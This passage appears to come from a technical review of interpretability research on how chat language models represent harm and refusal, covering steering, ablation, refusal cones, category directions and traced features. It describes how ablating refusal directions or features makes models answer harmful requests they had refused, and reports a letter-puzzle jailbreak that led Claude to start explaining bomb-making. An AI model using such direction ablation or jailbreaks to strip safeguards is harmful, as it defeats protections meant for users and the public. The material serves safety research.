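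The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example, where the answer was already "No" and steering might have had no effect. With the bomb, steering changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which in effect means that bomb-making is harmless. We would expect this change if the direction pushes the model towards negative or refusing words, but not if it raises the model's estimate of harm.

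The experiment still doesn't prove that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement of harm. The direction could raise the judged harm slightly while pushing much harder towards "No", and the answer would reflect only the combined effect. A better test would use neutral answer labels. If the model had to reply "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, with the letters swapped on half the trials, a push towards refusing words would favour neither answer, so any remaining change would be a change in judgement.

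The harmfulness result has been only partly reproduced. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered two other models along a harmfulness direction and counted how many of their judgements flipped. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 33% flipped, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 23% did at first. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama experiment and added a random direction of the same length as a control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and instead moved them towards "safe".

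An earlier attempt had found no effect because the steering was too weak. Steering that is too strong can also mislead, because it can disrupt the model so much that its answers change for reasons unrelated to harm. Comparing the results with those from a random direction of equal length helps to distinguish a real effect from this disruption. There is decent evidence that a harmfulness direction can change the judgement of some models, but it isn't safe to assume the same of every chat model.

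### Does "No" count as a refusal?

When Zhao and colleagues summarised the work on a forum, a reader objected to the label "refusal" because a model that says "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm is answering the question, not declining to answer it. If steering along the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, that casts doubt on the claim that the direction controls refusal.

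The researchers replied that the name mainly describes what the direction does. It leads the model to produce words that carry the meaning of refusal, which depend on the context. These may be an apology after an ordinary request, or "No" after a question with two permitted answers. They called this shallower than the refusal the reader had in mind, and said it would be interesting to find out whether models represent the idea of declining to answer at all. When the reader asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between "No" and "Certainly", the researchers expected that the steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes say something like "No".

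This answers the objection, but if the direction mostly promotes words of refusal, it is less than a decision about whether to help. It could still have all the effects that Arditi and colleagues measured, because controlling the opening words might be enough to control the rest of the reply. A chat model that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline, and one that doesn't often answers.

So the reply inversion task is better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. It gives good reason to think that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, but it's less clear what that direction is instead.

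### Two concepts or two stages of one computation

Zhao and colleagues took their two directions from different tokens, which could account for some of the difference between the directions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and changed only where they read the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12, where they lay almost along one axis, and were nearly orthogonal by layer 27. A researcher could therefore find one direction or two in the same model, depending on the layer.

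To test whether the separation was due only to position, Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The second harmfulness direction was the average over harmful answers minus the average over benign answers. The second refusal direction was the average over refusals minus the average over harmful answers that they had obtained by ablating the original refusal direction. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were similar, as were the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly orthogonal.

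The strongest evidence here is that directions from different positions matched, because if position explained everything, the similar directions would have come from the same position. The comparison between directions within the replies is less clear. The average over harmful answers appears in both formulas with opposite signs, which lowers their cosine similarity whatever the directions represent.

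It seems, then, that at least some models have different directions for harm and refusal in their later layers. That doesn't make the two independent. Consider a toy model with a harm direction h and a refusal direction r, both of length 1 and at right angles:

1. An early layer gives a request about bombs 2 units of h, and a request about cakes none.
2. A later layer adds 3 units of r for every unit of h.
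3. The model refuses if there are more than 4 units of r.

The bomb request ends up with 6 units of r, so the model refuses it. The cake request ends up with none, so the model answers it. Adding 2 units of h to the cake request early on makes the model refuse it and also answer "yes" to a question about harm, because that answer depends on h. Adding 6 units of r later also makes the model refuse, but h is still zero, so the model still answers "no" to the question about harm.

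The toy model reproduces the main steering results for harmless requests with a cosine similarity of exactly 0, even though its refusals depend entirely on its judgement of harm unless someone intervenes. Judging and refusing are two stages of one computation, and they are separate only in the sense that an experimenter can change the second without changing the first. Adding h caused refusals, which could not happen if the two were fully independent.

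The toy model can't reproduce a group of accepted requests with as much h as the refused ones. Something else would have to weaken the link between the stages to produce such a group. The clustering results suggest that such cases may exist, but they show only which cluster is nearer, not that the harm signal is equally strong.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found something close to the two-stage arrangement in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model built for English and Indian languages. They computed a harm direction from the prompt and a refusal direction from the point where the model gives its verdict, subtracting the average over compliant replies from the average over refusals. The two directions were nearly orthogonal at every layer, with cosine similarity of at most about 0.1.

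Adding the harm direction at layer 10 for every generated token turned 65% of the harmful requests that the model had complied with into refusals. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests, and a random direction of the same length affected about 13% of the harmful requests. Steering worked well at layers 5 to 10 but much less well at later layers. At layer 14, it produced refusals in only 29% of cases, perhaps because earlier layers had already determined whether the model would refuse.

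The harm direction also takes time to produce a refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it in a single pass through the network, refusing words became more likely at layer 10, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. The direction had to be present throughout the reply. They conclude that this model arrives at a refusal gradually, while generating text, which may be specific to models that write out their reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson could also change whether another reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, refused by supplying the start of its reasoning. An analysis that condemned the request made the model refuse seven out of seven harmless requests, and one that excused the request made it comply with six out of ten requests it had refused.

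Sarvam-30B also differs from the models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Steering along its refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five trials. The result is tentative because there were so few trials, but it suggests that the direction that best tracks a behaviour may not be the one that causes it.

### What refusal depends on in different models

If refusing is a later stage, the next question is what it uses from the earlier one. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests. The method, interchange patching, copies part of the activation from one request into the model's run on its partner and measures how far the result shifts. The experiment measured shifts in both the tendency to refuse and a moral judgement of approval or disapproval.

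Reblitz-Richardson restricted the copying to directions that carry moral content, as estimated from moral and neutral texts. Copying along 16 such directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying along a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and hardly at all on the rest of what the model represents about right and wrong. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal comes from outside the moral directions. The difference between judgement and refusal is still uncertain, because with 42 pairs its confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39.

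In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so both seem to draw on much the same information. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to conclude more.

Ablation shows the same contrast and tests separateness more directly, because it changes one ability and checks the other. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, the refusal rate on the test requests fell from 25% to zero, while the moral judgement score barely changed (0.73 compared with 0.75). In Llama, the same ablation lowered moral judgement accuracy from 0.75 to 0.60. Ablating random directions left it at about 0.75, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop.

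Moral judgement is broader than judging whether a request could cause harm, so these results don't directly contradict those from the reply inversion task. But they make it unlikely that every model separates judging from refusing to the same degree. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of only 0.08 between Llama's directions for refusing and for moral judgement, so this is another case where nearly orthogonal directions turned out not to be independent. Llama's refusal direction may still overlap with something the model uses to judge.

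### Harm varies by category more than refusal does

Zhao and colleagues also computed directions for separate categories of risk. They found that harmfulness directions may vary from one category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* similarly reports that directions for refusing harmful requests are highly consistent from one task to another.

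Taken at face value, these results suggest that partly separate harm signals feed one shared signal for refusing. An attack on the shared signal would then remove protection against every kind of harm, even if the earlier signals stayed intact.

But the choice of tokens could produce part of this pattern. The last token of an instruction differs between requests, and its activation carries a lot of information about the topic. Category directions would therefore differ there even if the model represented harm identically in every category. The last template token is the same in every prompt, and its activations vary much less. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy at the template token where the model commits to a reply, and got between 8.6 and 14.7 across four models. At tokens within the request, the estimates for three of those models were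 above 33.

Even unrelated directions overlap considerably in such a narrow space. The same study estimated that chance alone rarely produces a cosine similarity above 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model, whereas random directions in the full activation space typically have similarities near zero. Refusal directions for different categories would therefore look fairly similar whatever they represented. A fairer comparison would compute both harm and refusal directions for each category at both tokens, using harmful and harmless requests on the same topics.

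## Steering experiments on separate kinds of harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction that controls refusal and found one. There could be others, and a model may refuse to write hate speech differently from how it refuses to give legal advice. Later researchers searched for more refusal directions, computed a separate direction for each kind of refusal, and steered models using what distinguishes one kind of harm from the rest.

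### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and changed it in small steps until adding more of it to the activations made refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it also had to make the model answer harmful requests that it had refused, without changing its replies to harmless ones.

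They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions in amounts that are zero or positive:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The basis directions b are orthogonal, and their number n is the dimension of the cone. In a refusal cone, every mixture must have both properties, so Wollschläger and colleagues tested random mixtures as well as the basis directions during the optimisation. The definition rules out negative amounts because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal.

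The researchers sampled 256 directions from each finished cone, ablated them one at a time, and measured how often the model gave harmful answers. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they studied, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose, so there was no sharp limit. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was steep at five dimensions. Effectiveness declined less in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the largest model, 1,536 in the smallest) and so allow more orthogonal directions.

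It is tempting to read five dimensions as five mechanisms, but a model that makes a single decision can have a cone too. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 3, where a and b are the amounts of two orthogonal directions in the activation:

| Request and intervention | a | b | a + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 2 | 2 | 4 | refuses |
| Harmful, first direction ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 | answers |
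| Harmful, second direction ablated | 2 | 0 | 2 | answers |
| Harmful, equal mixture ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Harmless, no intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Harmless, 4 units of the first direction added | 4 | 0 | 4 | refuses |

Every other non-negative mixture of the two directions also works, both for causing refusal and for stopping it. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though it only compares one sum with one threshold. The dimension of a cone measures the number of different ways to influence refusal, which can be larger than the number of mechanisms that produce it.

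In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with one to five directions at once. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction produced nearly all of the effect, and different ways of choosing it often worked about equally well. They also studied harmless requests, such as a question about nuclear fusion, that came with an instruction to refuse everything. Five directions weren't enough to control those refusals. Ablation barely affected them in Llama, and in Qwen it made the replies incoherent. Ablating the directions for harmful requests also did little to stop them, so refusals that follow an instruction seem to rely on something else.

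In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that no single direction accounted for refusal of harmful requests in the larger Qwen 3 reasoning models. Ablating the lesser directions along with the main one weakened refusal, but adding them didn't reliably cause it. They therefore don't form a cone in Wollschläger and colleagues' sense, which requires both effects.

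### Why orthogonal directions can interact

If directions r and v are orthogonal and have length 1, ablating r leaves the amount of v unchanged:

v·(x − (x·r)r) = v·x − (x·r)(v·r) = v·x

The last step holds because v·r is zero. But the equation describes only the activation immediately after ablation. The next layer takes the whole activation as input and may add some v whenever r is present. In that case, removing r also prevents the layer from adding that v.

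Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction. They found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual difference-in-means direction, ran 128 harmful requests through the model, and measured the strength of each direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer. The researchers repeated the search with a penalty for violating this condition and found several directions that were independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating each one still produced more harmful answers than ablating a random direction, though the directions they found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together worked better,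 and ablating four outperformed ablating the difference in means.

This is good evidence that the directions aren't copies of one another. Wollschläger and colleagues also infer that several independent mechanisms drive refusal, which is less certain. In the toy model, removing a doesn't change the amount of b, yet both are added into the same sum. Ablating both can also have more effect than ablating one. If a harmful request gives a = b = 4, removing one leaves 4, which is still above the threshold, so the model answers only when both are removed. Two complete mechanisms, each able to produce a refusal alone, would behave differently, because ablating one would leave the other to refuse.

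The search may also have favoured similar directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated by steering with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Those experiments pooled all harmful requests. Joad and colleagues instead computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of request that a model should decline or not simply answer. Seven concern harmful or sensitive content, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 requests of that kind and on 32 harmless ones. They used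 chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

Joad and colleagues describe cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. In Gemma, the median over the 55 pairs of directions is 0.57, with a range from −0.06 to 0.92, the highest being between hate speech and help with crimes. The average is 0.71 among the seven content-related directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, since directions from fresh samples of the same kind had an average similarity above 0.95. However, most of the 11 directions share a pool of harmless prompts, which raises their similarity, as in the earlier worked example.

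In the same study, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless requests alone, as the average activation over those that the model refused minus the average over those it answered. This direction and the standard one should be similar if both represented refusal, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.10, which raises doubts about what these directions represent. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* similarly reports that activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses overlap with those for requests that it answers.

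The standard direction may therefore represent harmfulness more than refusal. That is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the last prompt token group by the model's behaviour. Some of the disagreement might arise because Joad and colleagues read a slightly earlier template token in Gemma, at a single layer.

### Steering along each direction

Joad and colleagues steered along all 11 directions on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. At the strengths in their main results, almost every direction made the models refuse almost everything:

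| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen | 50–97% | 47–100% |

The low figures for Llama and Qwen all come from the direction for incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together.

At these strengths, though, the directions could hardly have looked different. Once a model refuses nearly every request, there is no room left for one direction to have more effect than another. The weaker settings that Joad and colleagues tried on Gemma are more informative. These are the shares of harmless requests that it refused:

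| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% |
| Treating the model as a person | 24% | 38% | 66% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 65% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% |

At strength 30, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so the directions clearly differ in how strongly they push towards refusal. They may still offer the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Steering along the crime direction at strength 30 made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for treating the model as a person gave nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%, but only at strength 60. This is consistent with a weaker version of the single-knob idea, in which the 11 directions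 have the same effect but need different strengths to produce it. But Gemma refused at least 89% of the harmful requests at every one of these strengths, so only the harmless requests could show much difference between the directions.

Overlap with a common safety direction doesn't fully explain why such different directions have similar effects. The direction for incomplete requests has a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the one computed from WildGuard's harmful prompts, so steering along it at strength 100 adds only about 13 units of the WildGuard direction. Gemma refused 94% of harmless requests under that steering, but only 25% when steered with 10 units of the WildGuard direction itself and 59% with 30 units. Later layers might convert the incomplete-request direction into refusal in some other way.

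The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Steering Gemma along the incomplete-request direction mostly produced replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean", which the automatic judge can count as refusals. The judge can therefore give the same score to a refusal to help with a theft and a reply that the question is unclear.

### Whether a model refuses and how it explains the refusal

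Joad and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons that steered models gave for refusing, using 25 harmful requests per direction. Gemma's explanations always cited its own limitations when it was steered with the directions for requests beyond its abilities and for treating it as a person. They always cited safety or ethics with three of the content-related directions. Llama's explanations were more mixed. In Qwen, the incomplete-request direction made the model stop refusing 60% of the requests, so it didn't work as a refusal direction there.

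The explanations might differ because the prompts covered different topics. To check, Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then rebuilt the directions. Steering along one of the rebuilt directions raised the number of refusals in which Gemma cited its own limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had small effects of the kind expected, and two had none, so the directions seem to capture the type of refusal only partly.

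Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested how adding a harm direction changes the wording of Gemma's refusals. They used only ten test prompts, which asked about Gemma's own instructions, such as its system prompt. Gemma already declines to answer these questions without steering. Adding the harm direction raised the number of safety-related words and phrases from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. Part of this increase is a move to more formulaic refusals, because the list of counted phrases included stock ones such as "I cannot provide". Gemma still refused in most cases, but now described the disclosure as harmful.

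### Removing one direction at a time

Ablation made the 11 directions look much less alike. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and measured how many previously refused requests the model no longer refused. The test requests came from all 11 kinds:

| Direction removed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 11 separate directions | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
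| "Mixed" direction in the main results | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |
| Equal mixture of all 11 kinds, average of five samples | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Curated safety direction | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

The first two rows show the main result. Joad and colleagues interpret it as evidence that single directions transfer poorly and that a mixed direction captures a core shared by all the refusals. The last two rows, from their detailed results, make this interpretation less convincing.

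The paper describes the mixed direction as drawing on the 11 kinds in turn, but its scores don't match those of any direction built that way. Qwen's 87.1% is the score of the curated direction, which comes from WildGuard data alone. The figures for Gemma and Llama match the best of five directions built from more selectively chosen prompts. Equal mixtures did much worse on average. In all three models, the curated direction either beat the best mixture or came within ten percentage points of it, so a direction doesn't need to combine all 11 kinds to work well.

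The low scores in Gemma aren't good evidence for separate mechanisms either. If refusals of unqualified advice depended on their own direction, ablating it should have stopped those refusals, which were part of the test. However, ablating that direction, or the one for incomplete requests, stopped no refusals of any kind. Adding these directions causes refusal, but Gemma's ordinary refusals don't depend on them. The ablations may have failed partly because Joad and colleagues used a fixed layer and token, whereas Arditi and colleagues had searched many layers and tokens for a direction that worked when ablated.

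Joad and colleagues write that ablating a safety direction removes most refusals of harmful requests, but their main table gives only 1.8% for the WildGuard safety direction in Gemma. They are most likely referring to the curated direction, which also comes from WildGuard. The researchers selected prompts for the curated direction using refusal labels in the dataset, and for the other direction using the model's own replies. Since such a choice can move a result from about 2% to 76%, a low score for one direction is weak evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

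In Gemma, ablating the curated direction stopped 95.7% of refusals in the seven content-related kinds but only 25.0% in the other four. So in Gemma, one direction controls nearly all refusals of harmful or sensitive requests, but not most other refusals. The difference between the two groups was smaller in Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%) and Llama (64.5% and 53.3%).

### Shared and specialised features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues examined Gemma with sparse autoencoders that had 16,384 features each. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each feature was active on refused requests than on harmless requests the model answered. Steering along the average of the top ten features again raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and steering along random features had much weaker effects.

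They then compared the top 1,000 features for each kind. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, and the numbers were similar at the other two layers they studied. They describe a shared core of refusal features and a tail of specialised ones, some active on requests for threatening messages and others on requests to transcribe audio. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of largely the same features.

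The shared core may be much smaller than the 893 features these lists suggest. According to Khindkar and Povarova, a dictionary of this size at layer 20 has only about 91 active features on an average token. Across a few dozen similar activations, far fewer than 1,000 features may be more active on the refused requests. The rest of each list would then be ties, mostly between features that were never active. If the ranking breaks ties in the same order every time, the same inactive features will appear in all 11 lists. There could still be a shared core, because the steering results don't depend on these long lists.

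The descriptions of the features are also uncertain. GPT-4 wrote them after seeing the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and it could describe the same feature very differently depending on the dataset. It described one feature as being about missing or external content in the combined data, but about malware and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) in a set of crime-related requests. Such a feature might represent something both kinds of request share, or it might have no simple meaning.

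Khindkar and Povarova give more direct evidence for specialised features, because they changed one kind of refusal and checked the other. Ablating 250 features associated with harmful requests cut Gemma's refusals of such requests from 100% to 55%, while it still refused every question about its own instructions. Ablating 250 features associated with those questions cut refusals of them from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Ablating random features made no difference. Most of the lost refusals to questions about its instructions became polite deflections, so Gemma rarely disclosed more than before. The two kinds of refusal are partly separate, but refusing to answer questions about its instructions doesn't concern harm.

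### What remains after removing general harm

Park and colleagues compared kinds of harm using the 11 CatQA categories and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests for each category, and another 100 pairs from all the categories together. For each set, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. This gave a direction c for each category and a general harm direction g. They then removed the component along g from each category direction, leaving the residual c − (c·g)g, where g has length 1.

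The harmful and harmless requests in each pair match in topic and sentence form. But Park and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal still varied together.

The researchers first used reply inversion, in which the model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. They used only harmless requests and added one residual at a time. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects, and the other five had little or no effect.

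The models largely agreed on the order of the categories. The rank correlation for each pair of models was between 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. A second set of requests gave similar results. Agreement this close would be unlikely if the residuals were mostly noise. The sizes of the effects aren't comparable across models, because Qwen needed much stronger steering.

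Park and colleagues also added the residuals to ordinary harmless requests to see whether the models would refuse. The models agreed less about this, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, two categories showed a striking contrast:

| Residual added to Qwen | Increase in harmful judgements | Refusals caused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
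| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

In counts out of 99 requests, the hate residual changed about 60 judgements and caused one refusal, while the illegal-activity residual changed about five judgements and caused seven refusals. A difference of six refusals is too small to show that illegal activity has a special route to refusal. The hate result is more secure, and it shows that a large change in judged harm needn't lead to refusal. Still, judgements and refusals usually rose together, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model.

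Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry harmfulness of their own, while others mainly encode the subject. But a model with a single harm signal could produce the same pattern if that signal doesn't point exactly along the average of the categories. Suppose the category directions for hate and fraud are (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), so their residuals are (0, 3) and (0, −3). Now suppose the model judges harm by one score, 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second:

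| Added to a harmless request | Change in harm score |
|---|---|
| Full hate direction | +5.0 |
| Full fraud direction | +1.4 |
| Hate residual | +1.8 |
| Fraud residual | −1.8 |

The hate residual raises the score and could change the answer to "Certainly". The fraud residual lowers the score, but the answer to a harmless request is already "No", so it stays the same. An experimenter would conclude that only the hate residual carries harm, although the model has one harm score and both categories raise it. The same problem is likely with real data, because the residuals nearly cancel when the general direction is close to the average of the categories. Adding the residuals to requests that the model already judges harmful would show whether some residuals lower the score.

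### From a category residual to general harm

In their last experiment, Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer, where it was orthogonal to general harm, and measured the general harm signal in all later layers. Most residuals increased the later activations' cosine similarity with general harm more than random orthogonal directions did. The effect usually peaked when they added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with steering strength.

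One explanation is that later layers compute general harm partly from category signals. For example, if a layer outputs half a unit of general harm for each unit of the hate residual in its input, adding 3 units of the residual produces 1.5 units of general harm. The model would then have partly separate signals for kinds of harm in earlier layers and a more general signal in later ones.

The other explanation, which requires no such computation, is that the general harm direction changes between layers. Park and colleagues calculated it separately at each layer. Suppose it points along (1, 0) at layer 10 and along (0.8, 0.6) at layer 20. A residual of (0, 1) is orthogonal to the first but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the second. The residual stream could carry it forward unchanged, and it would register as general harm at layer 20. Random directions can't rule this out, because they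 are unlikely to align with the later harm direction, whereas a vector computed from harmful prompts might.

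## Evidence from sparse features and traced circuits

Park and colleagues' last experiment couldn't establish whether later layers compute general harm from signals for particular harms. To find out, researchers have to trace how internal signals affect one another, which they have done for a few refusals by splitting activations into sparse features and finding which features drive which. In the best-studied case, features for specific harms feed a more general harm feature.

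### Tracing a reply back through features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They did it with diagrams called attribution graphs, which take four steps to build:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes the input to the MLPs and reproduces their output from sparse features. This one had 30 million features across all layers.
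2. Run a prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add "error nodes" that make up any difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.
3. Pick one token of the reply and work backwards, computing how much each active feature contributed to that token and to other features.
4. Drop the features and connections that had little influence, and group the remaining features by meaning.

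The contribution in step 3 is a feature's activity multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later feature. Suppose a "harmful request" feature receives input from a feature for dangerous chemicals (activity 3, weight 2), a feature that marks the user's turn (activity 1, weight 1), and an error node that contributes 1. The total is 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, and three-quarters of it comes from the chemicals feature. If the error node contributed 20 instead, most of the total would be unexplained.

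A graph describes the substitute model, so it's only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### A refusal about bleach and ammonia

One prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone but refuses this request, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced what led the model to produce that token.

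The words "bleach" and "ammonia" activated features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. These activated a group of "harmful request" features, which then activated features for refusing. Features that mark a conversation between a user and an assistant also contributed. The refusal features made the model more likely to output "I" and suppressed a separate group of features for warning the user.

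The researchers then suppressed three of these groups, one at a time:

| Features suppressed | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between user and assistant | An immediate warning |

Suppressing the signal for the specific danger also weakened the refusal features, so the refusal depended on it. Suppressing the general signal stopped the immediate refusal but left the model's knowledge of the danger intact, and that knowledge shaped the announcement. For this prompt, the danger of the chemicals and the harmfulness of the request were separate signals, and the first helped produce the second. However, the suppression set features to a negative multiple of their original values, which is a stronger intervention than switching them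 off.

Another example shows that a dangerous subject isn't enough to activate the general signal. A word puzzle got Claude to write "BOMB" by joining the first letters of other words, and Claude then started to comply with a request to explain how to make a bomb. Features for bombs were active on that word, but the features for harmful requests were weak or inactive. When the researchers activated a "make a bomb" feature on the same word, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply, harmful-request features became active too. Claude seems to have needed to combine the subject, bombs, with the user's request to make one.

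Lindsey and colleagues estimated connection weights that hold across prompts. They found features for assassination, criminals and blackmail upstream of a general harmful-request feature. They also traced replies to 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that regularly influenced refusals. These features fell into loose groups by meaning, which suggests that the general stage is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

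This is direct evidence that a model can compute general harm from particular harms, but it comes from one model and selected examples. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases are successes, which the researchers describe as existence proofs.

The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a less successful case. Claude refused a request to put together the letters "B O M B" and explain how to make one, but the graph contained no features specific to making bombs. Tracing back from the early harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes. Because the word "make" seemed to have little effect in the graph, the researchers replaced it with "detect". Claude refused that harmless request too, so harmful-request features can evidently respond to something other than harm. The researchers speculate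 that the spaced-out letters resemble jailbreaks from training, though they found no feature for this.

### Whether fine-tuning assembles the general feature

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns many separate kinds of harm during pretraining on ordinary text, and that fine-tuning combines them into general "harmful request" features that trigger refusal. Features for specific harms, such as backdoors in hacking, were mostly active on pretraining-style text, while the general features were mostly active in conversations where a user asked for something harmful. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data also contained very few refusal features.

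That last observation is weak support. A dictionary learns features from its training text, and assistants' refusals are rare in ordinary text, so the dictionary would contain few refusal features even if the model already had them. A better test would compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

*SafeEvo* (2026) looks for refusal circuits in models that have only been pretrained and follows them through later safety training. It reports that the pretrained models contain small circuits that can produce refusals by themselves, and that ablating these circuits cut refusal rates to between 0% and 0.63%. Some of the machinery for refusing therefore seems to exist before safety training, which fits the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing parts rather than building the refusal stage from nothing.

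### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link from harm to refusal in chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used seven CatQA categories of harm that the models reliably refused. For each category, they took the SAE features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, ranked them by their estimated effect on whether a reply would begin with "I", and kept the top 20.

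Seven features appeared in all seven of Gemma's sets, and ten appeared in all of Llama's. The researchers called these shared features refusal features and the rest harm features. Reversing the refusal features, by multiplying their activity by a negative number, produced many more harmful answers than reversing the category-specific harm features, even when those came from the category under test. In Llama, reversing the harm features alone did little.

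Next, they reversed the harm features and measured how far the refusal features fell at the template tokens after the request. As a control, they used random sets of features 100 times larger:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, harm features reversed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, random features reversed | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in probability of "I", harm features reversed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
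| Drop in probability of "I", random features reversed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

So category-specific features help drive shared ones, as in Claude. It's less clear that the two sets represent harm and refusal. Yeo and colleagues classed a feature as refusal if all seven categories shared it and as harm otherwise. A general harmfulness feature would therefore have been classed as refusal, and a feature for refusing only one kind of request would have been classed as harm. All the candidates also had to lie close to the refusal direction, which could exclude harm features that point elsewhere.

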